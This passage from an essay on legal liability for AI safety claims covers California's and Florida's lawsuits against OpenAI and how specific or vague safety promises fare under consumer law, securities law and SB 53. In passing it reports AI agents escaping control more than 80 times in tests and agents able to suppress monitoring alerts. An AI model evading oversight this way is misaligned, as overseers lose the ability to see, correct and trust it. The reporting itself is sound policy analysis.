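Bonta also accuses OpenAI of hiding how often such incidents happen. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during tests, but had publicly disclosed only 27 of those cases. The others may have been trivial, but the state says OpenAI refused to give it enough detail to tell.

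OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit appeared to single the company out for a problem that every major AI developer had identified. He pointed to the detailed technical and independent reports that OpenAI had published since the attack (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Bonta used some of those disclosures against the company, citing its October report that agents inside OpenAI could suppress monitoring alerts and a later report that more capable models are harder to supervise.

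Companies may therefore conclude that publishing less is safer. But if OpenAI had hidden the problem and investigators had found it, the accusation of deception would have been much stronger.

The state wants a court to change how OpenAI works, take away any profits from the alleged violations and impose penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of two OpenAI organisations. The penalties would total $400,000 if the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, but could reach $5 billion if it counted a million misled customers. California courts have used broad counts before. In 2022 an appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic implants, because the company had sent out so many misleading materials.

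Even if a court decides that OpenAI's assurances were too vague to mislead anyone, the state could still argue that the testing was unfair or a public nuisance, because those arguments don't depend on what OpenAI said about it. There, OpenAI's long record of warning about AI-powered cyberattacks may hurt the company more than its promises do, because the state uses those warnings to show that OpenAI could have foreseen the attack.

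At least eight other states had already sued OpenAI, mainly over harm to ChatGPT users. Florida sued first, on 1 June. *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026), from the Florida Attorney General's Office, accuses the company of concealing serious risks and suppressing internal warnings. Florida also wants to hold Sam Altman personally liable.

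Florida's complaint against OpenAI quotes both vague and specific safety claims. OpenAI called safety "core to our mission" and told parents in LinkedIn advertisements that "always-on teen safety protections" were built into ChatGPT, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*. The advertisements are probably the more useful evidence, because a court can check whether the protections were always on, and parents might well have relied on that claim when deciding whether to let a child use ChatGPT.

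### Three sentences compared

The table shows three sentences about safety that an AI company might publish, and how useful each would be to someone suing the company if it later turned out to be careless.

| Sentence | Consumer law | Securities law | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Safety is our priority" | Weak | Weak | Weak |
| "We will pause if X" | Moderate | Moderate | Strong if it is in the company's framework |
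| "We test every model before release" | Strong | Strong if it matters to investors | Strong |

The claim **"Safety is our priority"** carries the least legal risk for a company because it doesn't define safety or specify what the company would give up for it. A company could spend 1% of its budget on safety and sincerely believe the claim. Boeing's case suggests that the claim becomes riskier when a company uses it to reassure people after an accident while staff are warning managers about the same fault.

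A pledge such as "We will pause if X" is specific if outsiders can observe X, for example a model passing a named test of hacking ability. But it is a promise, and breaking a promise isn't the same as lying. In a securities case, investors would usually need evidence that the company never meant to pause, or kept repeating the promise after deciding not to. Consumer regulators don't have to prove intent, but they would have to show that the promise affected customers' choices.

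SB 53 changes this by requiring large developers to follow their own frameworks. If a developer promises in its framework to pause and then doesn't, the state doesn't have to establish what its leaders intended. The developer's safest course is to remove the promise before it applies. Anthropic removed such a promise in February 2026, after the law took effect.

**"We test every model before release"** is the most dangerous of the three, because it describes what the company does now, and one untested model makes it false. This could happen almost by accident if the company retrains a tested model and releases the new version without repeating the tests. The company may think of it as the same model, but a customer probably wouldn't.

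The word "test" is vague enough that the company could run a few automated questions for an hour and say it had tested the model. But a regulator would ask what a reasonable customer takes the word to mean, and a hospital would probably expect more testing than that.

### Promising less

Specific safety claims are the most useful to the public but also the most likely to lead to a lawsuit, so a company's lawyers might advise it to replace "we test every model before release" with "safety is our priority."

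The strength of this temptation depends on the size of the penalty. Suppose a specific promise would earn a company an extra $50 million. A careful company has a 2% chance of breaking it by mistake, and a careless one has a 30% chance of breaking it.

| Cost of breaking the promise | Careful company's expected cost | Careless company's expected cost | Who makes the promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $2 million | $30 million | Both |
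| $500 million | $10 million | $150 million | Only the careful company |
| $5 billion | $100 million | $1.5 billion | Neither |

When the legal penalty is moderate, only the careful company can afford to promise safety, so the promise becomes evidence of care. If the penalty is too high, even the careful company makes no promise.

Something like this may have happened with climate promises. South Pole, a climate consultancy, surveyed more than 1,200 companies in 2022 and found that nearly a quarter of those with science-based climate targets did not plan to publicise them. They may have feared lawsuits, but they may also have feared criticism from journalists and others if they missed their targets.

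Supporters of mandatory disclosure reply that a company can't avoid legal risk by keeping quiet if the law requires it to disclose. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they judge whether a model could cause a catastrophe, how they reduce that risk and how they protect the model's weights. A company breaks the law if it leaves these out or lies about them.

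This stops a company from staying silent, but the company can still promise less. The developer still decides which level of danger is acceptable and what to do about it. It could write a framework with rules so undemanding that it would almost never break them. The Illinois audits won't fix this if auditors only check whether a company followed its own rules.

If the law set a minimum list of tests that developers must run, a company couldn't avoid those tests by leaving them out of its framework. But legislators would have to choose the tests, which is difficult while experts disagree about what makes AI safe, and a bad test could remain in the law for years.

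Disclosure at least makes it harder for a company to weaken a promise unnoticed. When a large developer makes an important change to its framework, California requires it to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Customers, employees and rivals can then compare the two versions and decide whether they still trust the company.
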